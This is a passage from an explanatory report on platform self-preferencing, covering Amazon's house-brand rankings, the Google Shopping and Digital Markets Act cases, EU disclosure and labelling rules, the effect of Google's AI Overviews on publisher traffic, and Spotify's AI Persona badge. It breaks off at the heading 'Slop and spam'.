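In March 2024 Amazon told the European Commission that its ranking models don't distinguish between its own products and those of others. Waldfogel points out that if the rankings were neutral by then, they must have favoured Amazon's brands before the October change. Alternatively, the earlier rankings were fair and Amazon later pushed its brands too low. He doesn't claim that shoppers gained. Amazon made the change soon after almost all the shopping tasks in the browser experiment had taken place. The change resembled the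 demotion that Farronato and her co-authors had simulated, and their estimates suggest that shoppers barely benefited.

The FTC's complaint alleges that Amazon places its own products above ones it "knows are of better quality" (quoted in Jürgensmeier and Skiera). None of the studies could establish what Amazon knew, but its internal records might. In 2024 Judge John Chun let the FTC's case proceed but dismissed some of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). According to Action Network's campaign page *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, Amazon asked in October 2026 to have part of the case dismissed.

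Both sides have filed their final pretrial answers, and a judge will hear the case without a jury in Seattle from 29 March 2027, according to Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*. The date may still move, as Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether delays in a separate California case should push it back. MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* describes the claims as related to Amazon's pricing, so the judge may say little about house brands.

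In Europe, Amazon had already settled an investigation in December 2022 by making binding commitments, without a fine. Copenhagen Economics' *Playing Favourites?* (2026) lists the decision among the main European cases on self-preferencing. It concerned the Buy Box, the part of a product page where Amazon features one seller's offer. Amazon promised to treat all sellers equally when choosing that offer, and to show a second one if its price or delivery differed enough. It also promised not to use other sellers' private data in its own retail business. These commitments affect who gets to sell a given product, but they don't address whether Amazon Basics batteries should appear above Duracell's in search results.

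### From batteries to songs

The benefit Farronato and her co-authors found depends on shoppers being able to recognise what they like. Amazon marks many of its house brands with a badge, and people who have bought one before are more likely to want another. Spotify's commissioned tracks carried invented artist names, so listeners could not knowingly seek out or avoid music from the same supplier. Some listeners may still prefer such tracks, but the shopping experiment is not evidence that they do.

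House brands also save buyers money. In the 2022 searches, Amazon's house brands cost about 30% less than other products with similar visible features. On a subscription service, the saving from a cheaper track goes to the platform instead. In Bourreau and Gaudin's model, listeners get a lower fee only if they know that the platform is steering them.

Visible features also reveal less about a song than about a pack of batteries. Reimers and Waldfogel applied both kinds of test to Spotify's New Music Friday. When they controlled for features such as tempo, danceability and the artist's earlier streams, songs from major labels seemed to rank 1.2 places too high. The outcome-based test again gave the opposite result, with major-label songs ranked about 4 places too low. They did not estimate what listeners lost, because subscribers don't pay for individual songs and their method requires a price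 for each item.

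## Google Shopping and the European rules on ranking

Amazon's 2022 commitments ended its European case before any court could decide when a platform may favour its own products, but courts did decide that question in Google's case over comparison shopping services. These services gather offers for a product from many online shops and list them with prices. The case took almost fourteen years, from the opening of the investigation in 2010 to the last judgment in 2024.

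### How Google ranked its own service

Google entered this market in Europe in 2004 with Froogle, which it later renamed Google Shopping. The service did badly at first, and an internal Google document from 2006 contained the sentence "Froogle simply doesn't work".

According to the European Commission's decision of June 2017, Google began in 2008 to put its own offers in a box with pictures and prices, at or near the top of the results page. Rival services could appear only as ordinary links, and Google's general ranking algorithms included adjustments that tended to push comparison sites down. Google did not apply these adjustments to its own service. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on page four.

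Few users look past the first page. The ten ordinary results on that page received about 95% of all clicks on ordinary results, and the first result on the second page received about 1%. Users might click on the top results because they are the most relevant, so the Commission also looked at how clicks change when a result moves. A result that dropped from first place to third lost about half its clicks.

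Traffic to Google's service grew 45-fold in the UK and 35-fold in Germany after the changes began there, but the service started with very few visitors. Stronger evidence of the changes' effect comes from certain rival sites, which suddenly lost up to 85% of their traffic in the UK, 92% in Germany and 80% in France. The Commission found no other explanation for these losses.

Google blamed the rivals' decline on the growth of Amazon and similar marketplaces. It also compared countries where it had introduced its product boxes with countries where it hadn't, and found little difference in rivals' traffic. This comparison did not persuade the judges because it isolated the effect of the boxes, while the Commission had objected to the boxes and the demotions together.

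The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion. Feyler and Postal (2023) point out in *Can Self-Preferencing Algorithms Be Pro-Competitive?* that the US Federal Trade Commission had investigated similar conduct and reached a different conclusion in 2013.

### What the courts required

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. The EU's General Court upheld most of the Google Shopping decision in November 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024.

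The Court of Justice held that a dominant company does not always depart from competition on the merits (competition through better products, lower prices and the like) when it treats its own products better than its competitors'. Self-preferencing is therefore not unlawful in itself, and the Commission has to show that the company departed from such competition in the circumstances of the case and that its conduct was at least capable of restricting competition. The company can still defend itself by proving an objective justification, such as a benefit to consumers that outweighs the harm.

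Three circumstances counted against Google. Comparison sites needed visitors from its search engine, since visitors attract retailers and make a site more useful. Users concentrate on the first few results. Rivals got a large share of their traffic from Google and could not effectively replace it from other sources. Google had used this position to promote its own service and demote its rivals, which the courts considered discriminatory. The General Court also thought it abnormal for a search engine to promote its own results in this way, because its value depends on being open to results from outside.

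The Commission needed evidence of potential effects on competition, but it did not have to prove that any rival had left the market or that the rivals were as efficient as Google. The General Court left the fine unchanged but struck out a finding that Google had also harmed competition between general search engines, because the Commission had not shown even potential effects there.

The test could apply to Spotify or Netflix if either were dominant. A musician might argue, much as the comparison sites did about Google, that no other source can replace the listeners Spotify's playlists bring in. The musician would also have to prove that Spotify is dominant in a properly defined market and that its playlists tend to exclude competitors. Spotify holds most of the evidence. The argument is weaker for Netflix because it selects and buys its catalogue, so few people expect it to be open to everyone's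 work.

### A rule that doesn't depend on effects

The dispute over Google Shopping continued after a final judgment. Google told a tribunal in 2026 that its changes had ended the abuse, according to Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*. In July a Stockholm court awarded damages to Klarna for harm to the comparison service it owns. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, puts Google's loss at £950 million and reports a finding that the abuse never stopped.

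The Digital Markets Act (DMA) gives regulators a simpler way to act against self-preferencing. Article 6(5) prohibits a gatekeeper from ranking its own services and products more favourably than similar ones from third parties, and requires it to apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to the ranking. The Commission doesn't have to prove harm, and the article contains no exception for favouritism that benefits users.

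The Act defines ranking broadly. It covers the relevance a search engine gives to its results, and the relative prominence of goods or services on marketplaces, app stores, social networks, video-sharing platforms and virtual assistants. The definition applies whatever technology is used and even if there is only one result, as when a voice assistant gives a single answer.

The duty applies only to services that the Commission has designated. A company normally qualifies if it has an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion. It normally also needs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The service must belong to a type listed in the Act. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has eight designated services, including Google Search, YouTube and Google Play, according to the European Commission's *Case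 DMA.100193* (2026). The Commission has also designated Amazon's marketplace, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

Neither Spotify nor Netflix is covered, because the list contains no category for subscription streaming. Size is probably not the obstacle, since both companies are worth more than €75 billion. Netflix does not fit the category of video-sharing platforms because it chooses its own catalogue, while those platforms carry videos that users upload and for which the provider has no editorial responsibility. Spotify is arguably closer to an online intermediary, but in that category business users deal directly with consumers, whereas Spotify licenses the music and sells the subscription itself.

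### Google's search case under the Act

On 23 July 2026 the Commission decided that Google had been breaking Article 6(5) through Google Search since March 2024, when the duty began to apply. Under the Commission's three-part test, a breach requires that Google offers a service distinct from its search engine and shows it in or beside the search results, that third parties offer similar services that also appear there, and that Google treats its own service more favourably.

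Nine services met the test, among them shopping, flights, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games. When someone searches for "play solitaire", Google displays a game that its own programmers wrote. The Commission considered games a distinct service because EU law defines a search engine as a service that finds information on other websites, and playing a game on the results page is a different activity. It considered the sports panel distinct because Google fills it mainly with data licensed from a small group of suppliers, rather than data found by searching the web at large.

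Google replied that the law allows search results in any format, including direct answers, and that no search engine shows results from every website. It also wanted evidence that users regarded these features as separate services. The Commission accepted that results can take any format, but it judged purpose by what a feature does rather than by what users think of it. It also judged similarity by function, and it did not analyse effects.

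The fine was €460 million, which Rijo gives as about 0.13% of Alphabet's annual turnover. The threat of further penalties matters more, because the Commission could impose up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day Google failed to comply. That is about €49 million a day, so ten days at the maximum would cost more than the fine.

Google had 60 days to comply, either by giving rivals the same prominence as its own services or by removing that prominence from its own. On 8 September it introduced a new results page in Europe. One specialised search engine appears at the top, followed by two more with fewer details. Below them is a row of hotels, airlines or restaurants without features such as real-time prices, Reuters reported. Google's algorithm still decides the order.

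Google says that the changes "degrade the user experience for Europeans" and help intermediaries at the expense of local businesses. A Google official called them the largest fall in quality in the search engine's history. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*, points out that Google supplied every figure behind this warning. Some loss is plausible, because travellers now have to click through to another site to see a price. But that loss comes from removing a feature, which is only one way Google could have complied. It is weak evidence of what users would lose if Google kept the feature and gave rivals an equal one.

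The Commission had already welcomed Google's proposed changes to free hotel, flight and shopping results as substantial progress, but was still assessing shopping ads and sports, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Of the total fine, €430 million concerned Google's app store. In their *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), industry groups welcomed the decision but said how compliance would work in practice was unresolved. Google said in July that it was considering an appeal. The appeal it filed in September was against a separate order to share search data, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

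### Is fairness a workable standard?

When she announced the fines, the EU's competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, said that "the best products should succeed because they're better". Few economists would disagree with that aim, but many doubt that a ban on self-preferencing achieves it.

Michael Katz, a Berkeley economist who has consulted for large technology companies, argues in *Does it Matter if Competition is Fair or on the Merits?* (2024) that nobody has defined fairness clearly enough as a legal standard for companies to know what they may do. The main alternative, the consumer welfare standard, looks more exact because it depends on whether consumers lose surplus, but American courts also require proof that the conduct was not competition on the merits. Katz finds that the usual criteria for merit are largely the same as those for fairness. Both rule out deception, raising rivals'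 costs or lowering their quality, and taking too much advantage of past success.

He illustrates one of these with a nineteenth-century English case about game birds. The court accepted that a landowner could attract a neighbour's birds with food, but the neighbour could not use rockets to drive them back. Google's product boxes resembled the food, and its demotions resembled the rockets. But the distinction is hard to maintain in a ranked list. Katz notes that only one seller can have the top position, so a platform that lifts its own product pushes others down.

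Katz also shows how preferential placement can increase competition. Suppose a platform carries one established seller, and a newcomer wants to join. Buyers already know the established seller from past purchases but will not notice the newcomer unless the platform gives it the best position. The established seller can charge a monopoly price if it gets that position, but has to compete if the newcomer gets it, because buyers then consider both. A ban on preferential placement could therefore protect the established seller.

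In this example, the platform owns neither seller. The example could extend to a platform that introduces its own product against a powerful incumbent, such as a house brand of batteries against Duracell. It gives less support to a platform that promotes its own background music over hundreds of little-known musicians, because the musicians are then the ones listeners would otherwise overlook.

Feyler and Postal, who work for an economic consultancy, review models with differing results. In one, a marketplace that can steer buyers to its own goods earns more from each buyer, so it cuts the commission it charges other sellers to attract more buyers. Prices fall and consumers gain. In another, splitting the marketplace from the company's own retail business lowers prices, while banning self-preferencing without such a split can do harm. They conclude that authorities should examine each case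 individually.

The argument for a fixed rule is mainly practical. An authority that has to prove effects needs good evidence about what would otherwise have happened, and economists with detailed data still disagree about whether Amazon favours its house brands. A rival can also go out of business during a long case. The Commission took almost seven years to reach its decision on Google Shopping, compared with about 28 months under the DMA.

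A fixed rule will sometimes prohibit favouritism that helps users, as in the row of Aridor and Goncalves's table where the independent producer earns a lot elsewhere. The DMA reduces this risk by applying only to services that are important gateways to customers. Many suppliers depend on such services, and in that model their dependence makes an unbiased ranking beneficial. But the Commission designates a service mostly by its size, which is an imperfect measure of how much a given supplier depends on it.

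### Would the ban cover generated content?

The July decision does not cover Google's AI-written answers, so how Article 6(5) applies to a song or video that a gatekeeper generates must be inferred. Google's AI-written answers are also under a separate EU competition investigation, to which French publishers added a complaint in October (Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

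A gatekeeper would probably argue first that generated videos are part of its feed and not a distinct service or product. Google made a similar argument about its results page and lost. The closest comparison is the solitaire game, which Google wrote instead of finding on the web. Similarly, a generated video comes from the platform instead of its users. The introduction to the DMA also names videos on a video-sharing platform, and products given prominence in a social network's feed, as places where a gatekeeper could favour its own offering. However, Rijo reports that a Frankfurt court interpreted "separate product" narrowly in a case about Google's AI summaries.

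If the Commission continues to judge similarity by function, there should usually be a similar third-party item. For example, a generated comedy clip and a comedian's clip both entertain someone for thirty seconds. A gatekeeper could object that no outsider offers a clip made for one viewer. That objection would be more convincing for something interactive, such as a story the viewer can change, than for an ordinary video that suits its audience well.

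A personalised feed almost certainly counts as ranking. The definition covers relative prominence on social networks and video-sharing platforms, whatever the technology, and a feed that plays one video at a time gives that video all the prominence. A video that the system makes on the spot is a less certain case, because it never competes with uploaded videos for a place in a list, even though the viewer sees it instead of one of them.

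The hardest part is proving more favourable treatment. A generated video that comes first because viewers prefer it breaks no rule. But a gatekeeper could apply the same score to every item and still fill the feed with its own videos, if it had tuned its generator to that score and outside creators couldn't see how the score worked. A lawyer for the creators could argue under the second half of Article 6(5) that the ranking conditions were neither transparent nor fair, and the gatekeeper would reply that it had treated everyone identically.

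The ban also depends on ownership rather than cost. When the European Commission opened the Google case in 2024, it quoted a passage from the Act about products that a gatekeeper offers "itself or through a business user which it controls". As far as anyone has shown, Spotify did not own the production companies behind Perfect Fit Content. A designated service with a similar arrangement with independent suppliers could have the same reason to steer users towards the music as if it owned it, yet the ban on favouring its own products might not apply. The ban probably would apply if the service generated the same tracks itself.

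### What platforms must disclose

The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with transparency and risk. Article 27 requires online platforms to state in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommenders and any options users have to change them. Platforms must include the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Small companies are exempt.

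The article doesn't mention margin, but it makes no exception for commercial criteria, so a platform has to disclose margin if it is one of the most significant ones. It is hard to decide what counts as significant. In the earlier example of a generated track that suited the listener almost as well as its rival, a weight on margin of just over 0.05 was enough to put the generated track first. Margin then accounts for a tiny part of each score but decides the order whenever the scores are otherwise close, so a critic could call it decisive even if the platform calls it minor.

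Article 27 might also not cover a preference for cheaper content that comes from editors' choices rather than the ranking score. It does not require the platform to publish the weights or label the items that benefit. Spotify's general notice that an item's cost sometimes affects recommendations would probably satisfy it. The EU's 2019 regulation on platforms and their business users addressed ownership more directly. As adopted, it requires marketplaces and search engines to describe any different treatment they give their own goods and services, including in ranking.

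Stricter duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU once the Commission has designated them. Under Article 38, they must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, such as a feed in date order. A platform can still steer users without profiling them, for example by putting its own videos at the top of a feed that is the same for everyone. Amazon's daily page of discounted ebooks was not personalised either.

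| Service | DMA ban on self-preferencing | DSA duty to disclose main parameters | DSA duty to offer a version without profiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Facebook and Instagram | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon's marketplace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spotify | No | Probably, for content that creators upload | No |
| Netflix | No | No | No |

The very large platforms must also assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks from the design of their recommenders, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The listed risks include negative effects on fundamental rights, specifically including consumer protection, which could cover harmful steering. But each platform carries out its own assessment and may well conclude that favouring its own videos is ordinary business.

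Article 40 of the DSA may be more useful because it lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. The detailed procedure took effect in October 2025. A researcher who could connect steering to one of the listed risks might ask YouTube for the kind of data an outcome-based test needs, such as which users saw which videos and what they did next. Netflix has no duty under the DSA to share such data.

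Enforcement in 2025 and 2026 focused on other problems. In October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over researchers' access to public data, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. In January 2026 it extended its investigation of X's recommender, and in February it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive, partly because of its personalised recommendations. A Dutch court enforced users' right to choose a feed in October 2025, when it ordered Meta to let people in the Netherlands keep a feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram, because the apps kept returning them to the personalised one.

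### Labels on generated content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act adds a labelling duty that began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that machines can detect. An amendment gave companies with systems already on the market a few more months to add these marks.

Visible labels are required in fewer cases. Anyone who uses a system to make a deepfake, meaning realistic content that could pass for a real person, place or event, must disclose that it is artificial. The same applies to some text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. For obviously creative works, the disclosure can be discreet enough not to spoil the work.

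A platform that generated quiet piano music would have to add the machine-readable mark to it. It would probably not have to show listeners a label, because an original piece that imitates no particular performer is unlikely to count as a deepfake. Even with a label, listeners would learn only that AI made the track, not whether the platform owned it or saved a royalty by playing it.

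## Google's AI-written answers above publishers' pages

The product boxes in the Google Shopping case contained offers from shops, whereas AI Overviews, which Google launched in the US in May 2024, contain text that its own language model writes. They usually appear above all the ordinary results, and by July 2025 they reached 1.5 billion people a month, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. AI Mode, a separate version of the search engine, replaces the list of results with a conversation. Both generate text using pages by outside publishers, most of whom Google doesn't pay.

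### How Google makes an answer

Google first decides whether to show an Overview for a search. If so, it retrieves relevant pages and a language model summarizes them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compares this to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model uses retrieved documents as well as what it learned in training. Google adds links to supporting pages and places the summary on the results page.

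Google can use a publisher's page in two ways to produce its AI-written answers: training, which changes the model, and grounding, which means supplying the page to the model when someone asks a question. A publisher might object to one use and accept the other.

Google decides separately whether to show the Overview, so the Overview doesn't have to outscore publishers' pages to appear above them. Google could therefore rank every outside page fairly and still put its own answer first.

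### What happens to clicks

The most quoted figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which used browsing records from 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an Overview. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to those without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

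Google objected to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same figures but acknowledges that they cannot show cause and effect. Overviews might simply appear on easy questions, where fewer people would have clicked anyway.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. For two weeks, each used a browser extension built on a tool from two of the economists behind the Amazon experiment. The extension hid every Overview for 374 people and moved the other results up. It left Google unchanged for another 396 and sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode.

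About 42% of searches triggered an Overview, or would have if the extension hadn't hidden it. The table leaves out the AI Mode group.

| Outcome per search | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other sites, Overview triggered | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click, Overview triggered | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to other sites, no Overview triggered | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Clicks to other sites, Overview at the top | 0.32 | 0.60 |
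| Clicks to other sites, Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |

An Overview therefore reduced clicks to other sites by about 38%. In searches that would not have triggered an Overview, the extension changed nothing and the two groups behaved almost identically, as expected. The top ordinary result lost the most clicks, falling from 0.23 per search to 0.12 when an Overview appeared above it.

An Overview lower on the page made no visible difference to clicks. Moving Overviews down might not restore the lost clicks, though, because Google chooses their position and may put them lower when people are looking for a particular website.

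The experiment also removes much of the doubt about Pew's comparison. With Overviews hidden, the searches that would have triggered one led to 0.61 clicks, close to the 0.66 for other searches. At least among these participants, then, little of the gap arises because Overviews appear on easier questions. The two studies differ greatly in how often people click, so the relative fall is more reliable than either study's absolute numbers.

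Most searches had no Overview, which makes the total loss smaller. Across all searches, the average number of clicks per search fell from 0.64 to 0.52, or 19%. Over two weeks, the average person made about 7.6 fewer clicks on searches that triggered Overviews, or 13% of a total of 59. These figures are for desktop users in one country and are a little above the median fall of 10% in visits from Google that premium publishers reported in mid-2025, in a trade survey that *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites.

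*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses the US launch as a natural experiment, comparing English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in languages that the launch presumably didn't affect. It found that the English articles lost traffic. The estimated loss may be too low, because many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the US or use other search engines. But it could also include the effect of another change at the same time, such as English speakers turning to chatbots.

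Google said in August 2025 that the total number of clicks from its search engine to websites had been fairly stable over the previous year, and that slightly more of them were "quality clicks", where the visitor doesn't quickly return to the results. Total clicks could have stayed stable even if every Overview took clicks away, because the number of searches may have grown for other reasons. Google did not publish the underlying data.

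The experiment tests the second statement. If Overviews mainly removed visits in which people glance at a page and leave, the remaining visits should be longer on average. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* reports that an updated analysis by Agarwal and Sen found no difference in time on the site, how often people left at once, or how often they went back to searching.

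AI Mode seems to send even less traffic to publishers. People in that group averaged 0.36 clicks to other sites per conversation, although one conversation could contain several questions. But many dropped out or installed another extension to escape AI Mode, so those who stayed may not be typical.

### What Google gains

Google owes publishers no royalty when it sends people to their pages, so it saves none by answering a question itself, and it has to pay for the computing power behind each answer. The gain must come from keeping people's attention, either to show them advertising or to stop them from taking their questions to a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Google has placed advertisements in some AI Overviews since 2024.

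So far, the experiment shows no extra advertising clicks from Overviews. Searches that triggered an Overview averaged about 0.02 advertising clicks whether or not people saw it, though Agarwal and Sen warn that they could have missed a small effect. Other searches averaged 0.05 or 0.06. Overviews thus tend to appear on searches that bring in few advertising clicks, so Google puts little revenue at risk by answering them.

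More searches would also pay for the computing. People who saw Overviews made about 5% more searches than those who didn't, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The defensive motive is harder to test, because a two-week experiment among people who already use Google can't show how many would have left it over several years.

### Do users gain?

Publishers lose when clicks fall, but users may find it convenient to get an answer without clicking. Someone who wants to know the boiling point of ethanol is better off reading it at once than opening a page to find it. People who stop at the Overview presumably found it good enough.

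Yet participants in the experiment rated their searches the same with and without Overviews, averaging about 4 out of 5 in both groups for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Over 95% of these participants either noticed no change in Google during the two weeks or weren't sure.

A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. If each of the 7.6 visits that Overviews replaced would have taken a minute, a user saved about half a minute a day. Few people would notice that, and it would hardly change ratings on a five-point scale, but it would add up across more than a billion users. Agarwal and Sen also found that Overviews reduced clicks more among people over 37 and among people comfortable with AI tools, who may benefit more than the average suggests.

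Ratings also can't show whether the answers were right. A wrong answer that reads well can satisfy someone as much as a correct one, and a person who doesn't open the sources is less likely to notice the mistake. Measuring accuracy requires a separate check against the sources and the facts.

AI Mode scored much lower, at around 3 out of 5, even though the people who disliked it most had probably left. But the extension made participants use it for every search, including searches for a website they already knew. Someone who chooses AI Mode for a complicated question may well prefer it.

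Users rate their searches about equally with and without Overviews, so even a small benefit to Google is enough reason for it to put its own answer first.

### Answers that depend on their sources

Suppose a guide to pruning roses costs $50 to write and will get 3,000 visits from Google, each worth 2 cents in advertising. It will earn $60, so it is worth writing. If an Overview reduces those visits by 38%, the guide will earn about $37, and an author who expects this won't write it. The next Overview on roses will then have one fewer source, and everyone who would have read the guide can't.

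Google has a reason to avoid this outcome, like the platform in Keinan and Ben-Porat's model, which pays creators because its generator needs their work. But other AI companies can often read the same pages, so if Google paid to keep a source running, it would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with competitors. Google also gains attention immediately, while the damage may take years to appear because existing pages remain useful.

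Licence fees could replace some of the lost income. Agarwal and Sen expect large publishers to negotiate them more easily than small ones, which would concentrate money and visibility among companies that already have both. A fee also doesn't bring the subscribers or regular readers that a publisher gains from visits. Agarwal and Sen suggest these worries may explain why Reddit has hesitated to renew its licensing deal with Google.

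These studies measure traffic, and a publisher can lose traffic for some time before it publishes less. Better evidence of a shrinking supply comes from research on ChatGPT. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there fell by about 25% relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. When people ask a chatbot in private instead, they leave no public answer that others can read or that later models can learn from.

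The effect may vary by site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention research that found Overviews increased engagement on Reddit. A reader may be content with a summary of an encyclopedia article but still want to read a discussion in full or join it.

### When retrieval favours AI-written text

Some publishers may respond to lower income by having AI write their pages, which costs less. Such pages could have an unplanned advantage in retrieval. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2024), Dai and colleagues had language models rewrite human-written passages while keeping their meaning, then compared how retrieval systems ranked the two versions. Systems based on neural networks tended to rank the AI version higher, which the researchers called source bias.

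One explanation is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. AI-written text usually has low perplexity because a similar model produced it. Wang and colleagues argue in *Perplexity Trap* (2025) that retrieval systems built from language models treat low perplexity as a sign of relevance. They correct for this by estimating how much perplexity contributes to a document's score and subtracting that amount during ranking.

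The preference for AI rewrites can be reasonable. A rewrite can make a clumsy passage clearer without changing its meaning, and some readers would then rank it higher too. The preference is a problem when readers don't share it. Both papers tested research systems, so they don't show that Google's search engine behaves this way.

Source bias would also differ from self-preferencing, because it would help third-party AI content whether or not Google's model had written it. But it could worsen the supply problem. If retrieval favoured AI-written pages, Overviews would increasingly summarise summaries written by other models, and people who tested the recipe or attended the council meeting would get even fewer visits to their pages.

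### What publishers can refuse

Until 2026, publishers complained that they couldn't keep their pages out of Overviews without also hurting their place in ordinary search results. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone furthest in separating the two choices. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allowed the CMA to set rules for the company. It imposed its publisher rules on 3 June 2026.

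The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) obliges Google to let publishers withhold their pages from training and grounding without being penalised in ordinary search results. Google must also credit sources clearly and give publishers data on how people use their content in AI features. Most of these duties took effect after six months, on 3 December 2026. Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from grounding in search.

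Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, for ordinary search and for AI, so that they could block one and admit the other. The CMA considered this about as effective as the new controls but less proportionate. Even with separate crawlers, it would have had to monitor how Google used the pages internally. The CMA also rejected calls for separate choices on AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a publisher that wants the links in Overviews but fears the conversational AI Mode can't count on being able to accept only Overviews.

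The right to refuse improves a publisher's outside option, and the CMA expects it to help publishers negotiate payment. How much it helps depends on whether Google can find the same information elsewhere. If ten sites explain how to prune roses and one withdraws, Google can still write the answer from the other nine. The site that withdrew loses its link in the Overview, which still appears above its ordinary result. A newspaper with an exclusive investigation is in a better position, at least until other sites report the story.

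Agarwal and Sen doubt that an opt-out can restore much traffic. Links inside Overviews brought only about 8% of all clicks in their data, so a publisher gets few visits through the Overview whether it stays in or leaves. They suggest trying page designs with more prominent links. The CMA will track traffic and licensing deals, and says it may take further steps to secure a fair exchange of value.

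A second British rule, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), requires objective and non-discriminatory ranking of ordinary results, including inside AI features. It may protect a publisher from being unfairly ranked below another, but because it covers how Google ranks outside pages, it doesn't obviously stop Google from putting its own answer above them.

*UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google plans to offer its opt-out worldwide. The European Commission is examining whether the opt-out is enough. In December 2025 it opened an investigation into whether Google abuses its dominance by using publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. The case also covers Google's use of YouTube videos to train its models, so it concerns the terms on which Google gets content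 more than where its answers appear on the page.

The Commission asked publishers to answer a questionnaire about the opt-out by 28 August 2026. Their answers may determine whether the opt-out is judged sufficient, according to *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigation was still open at the end of October, when five French publishers' groups submitted evidence from the launch of Overviews in France on 22 July. Rijo reports that a fine could reach 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue. Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026) reports that French daily newspapers had also complained to their national competition authority in August.

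Chegg, an online education company, sued Google in the US in February 2025, and Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, followed in September. Both allege that Google uses its dominance in search to obtain content for its answers on terms that publishers can't refuse. Singh and Scott Morton (2026), cited by Agarwal and Sen, set out how a monopolisation case could treat Google as a dominant buyer of content. Reddit's shareholders have sued Reddit, alleging that it played down the traffic it was losing to Google's AI features.

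The experiment could matter in such cases because it shows that Overviews replace visits to publishers' pages. Courts in copyright disputes consider a similar question, whether a new use substitutes for the original. But Agarwal and Sen stress that the experiment doesn't establish a breach of copyright or competition law. A competition claim would also need proof that Google has market power and that its conduct shuts out rivals, and a copyright claim would need a comparison of the answers with the pages they draw on.

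## Spotify and AI-generated music

Google writes its own answers and puts them above the pages they draw on, and Spotify could do something similar with music. After Perfect Fit Content, Spotify's programme of discounted background tracks, musicians feared that it would push its own AI songs on listeners, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations* (2026). Nobody appears to have shown that Spotify does this. During 2026 it restricted recommendations of AI music from outsiders while preparing a paid tool to let subscribers make AI versions of existing songs.

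### The AI Persona badge

On 11 August 2026 Spotify announced an AI Persona badge for artist profiles that may not represent a real person. The badges began to appear in mid-September. By default, Spotify leaves these profiles out of its editorial playlists and algorithmic recommendations, but it can still recommend a profile's music to listeners who follow it.

Artists can declare that their profile is an AI Persona. Spotify's reviewers also look for profiles whose name and pictures seem to present a photorealistic, AI-generated person, starting with those above a certain audience size. They notify the artist, who can then disclose or appeal. Listeners who tap the badge see whether the artist or Spotify identified the profile as an AI Persona.

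The badge concerns the apparent performer, not how the music was made. *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* (Carman, 2026) gives the example of the Velvet Sundown, a fake band whose creators distributed AI-generated photographs of its imaginary members. A real singer can generate whole songs with AI without getting the badge, but a musician who plays every note may get one for appearing under an AI-generated face. For the music itself, Spotify relies on AI Credits, in which artists voluntarily disclose how they used AI.

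This leaves a gap where the incentive to cut costs is strongest. If a production company releases AI-generated piano music under an invented name with a picture of a lake, the rule as published may not cover it, because the profile shows no photorealistic person. Commissioned background music could therefore stay on playlists even if it is AI-generated.

### Slop and spam

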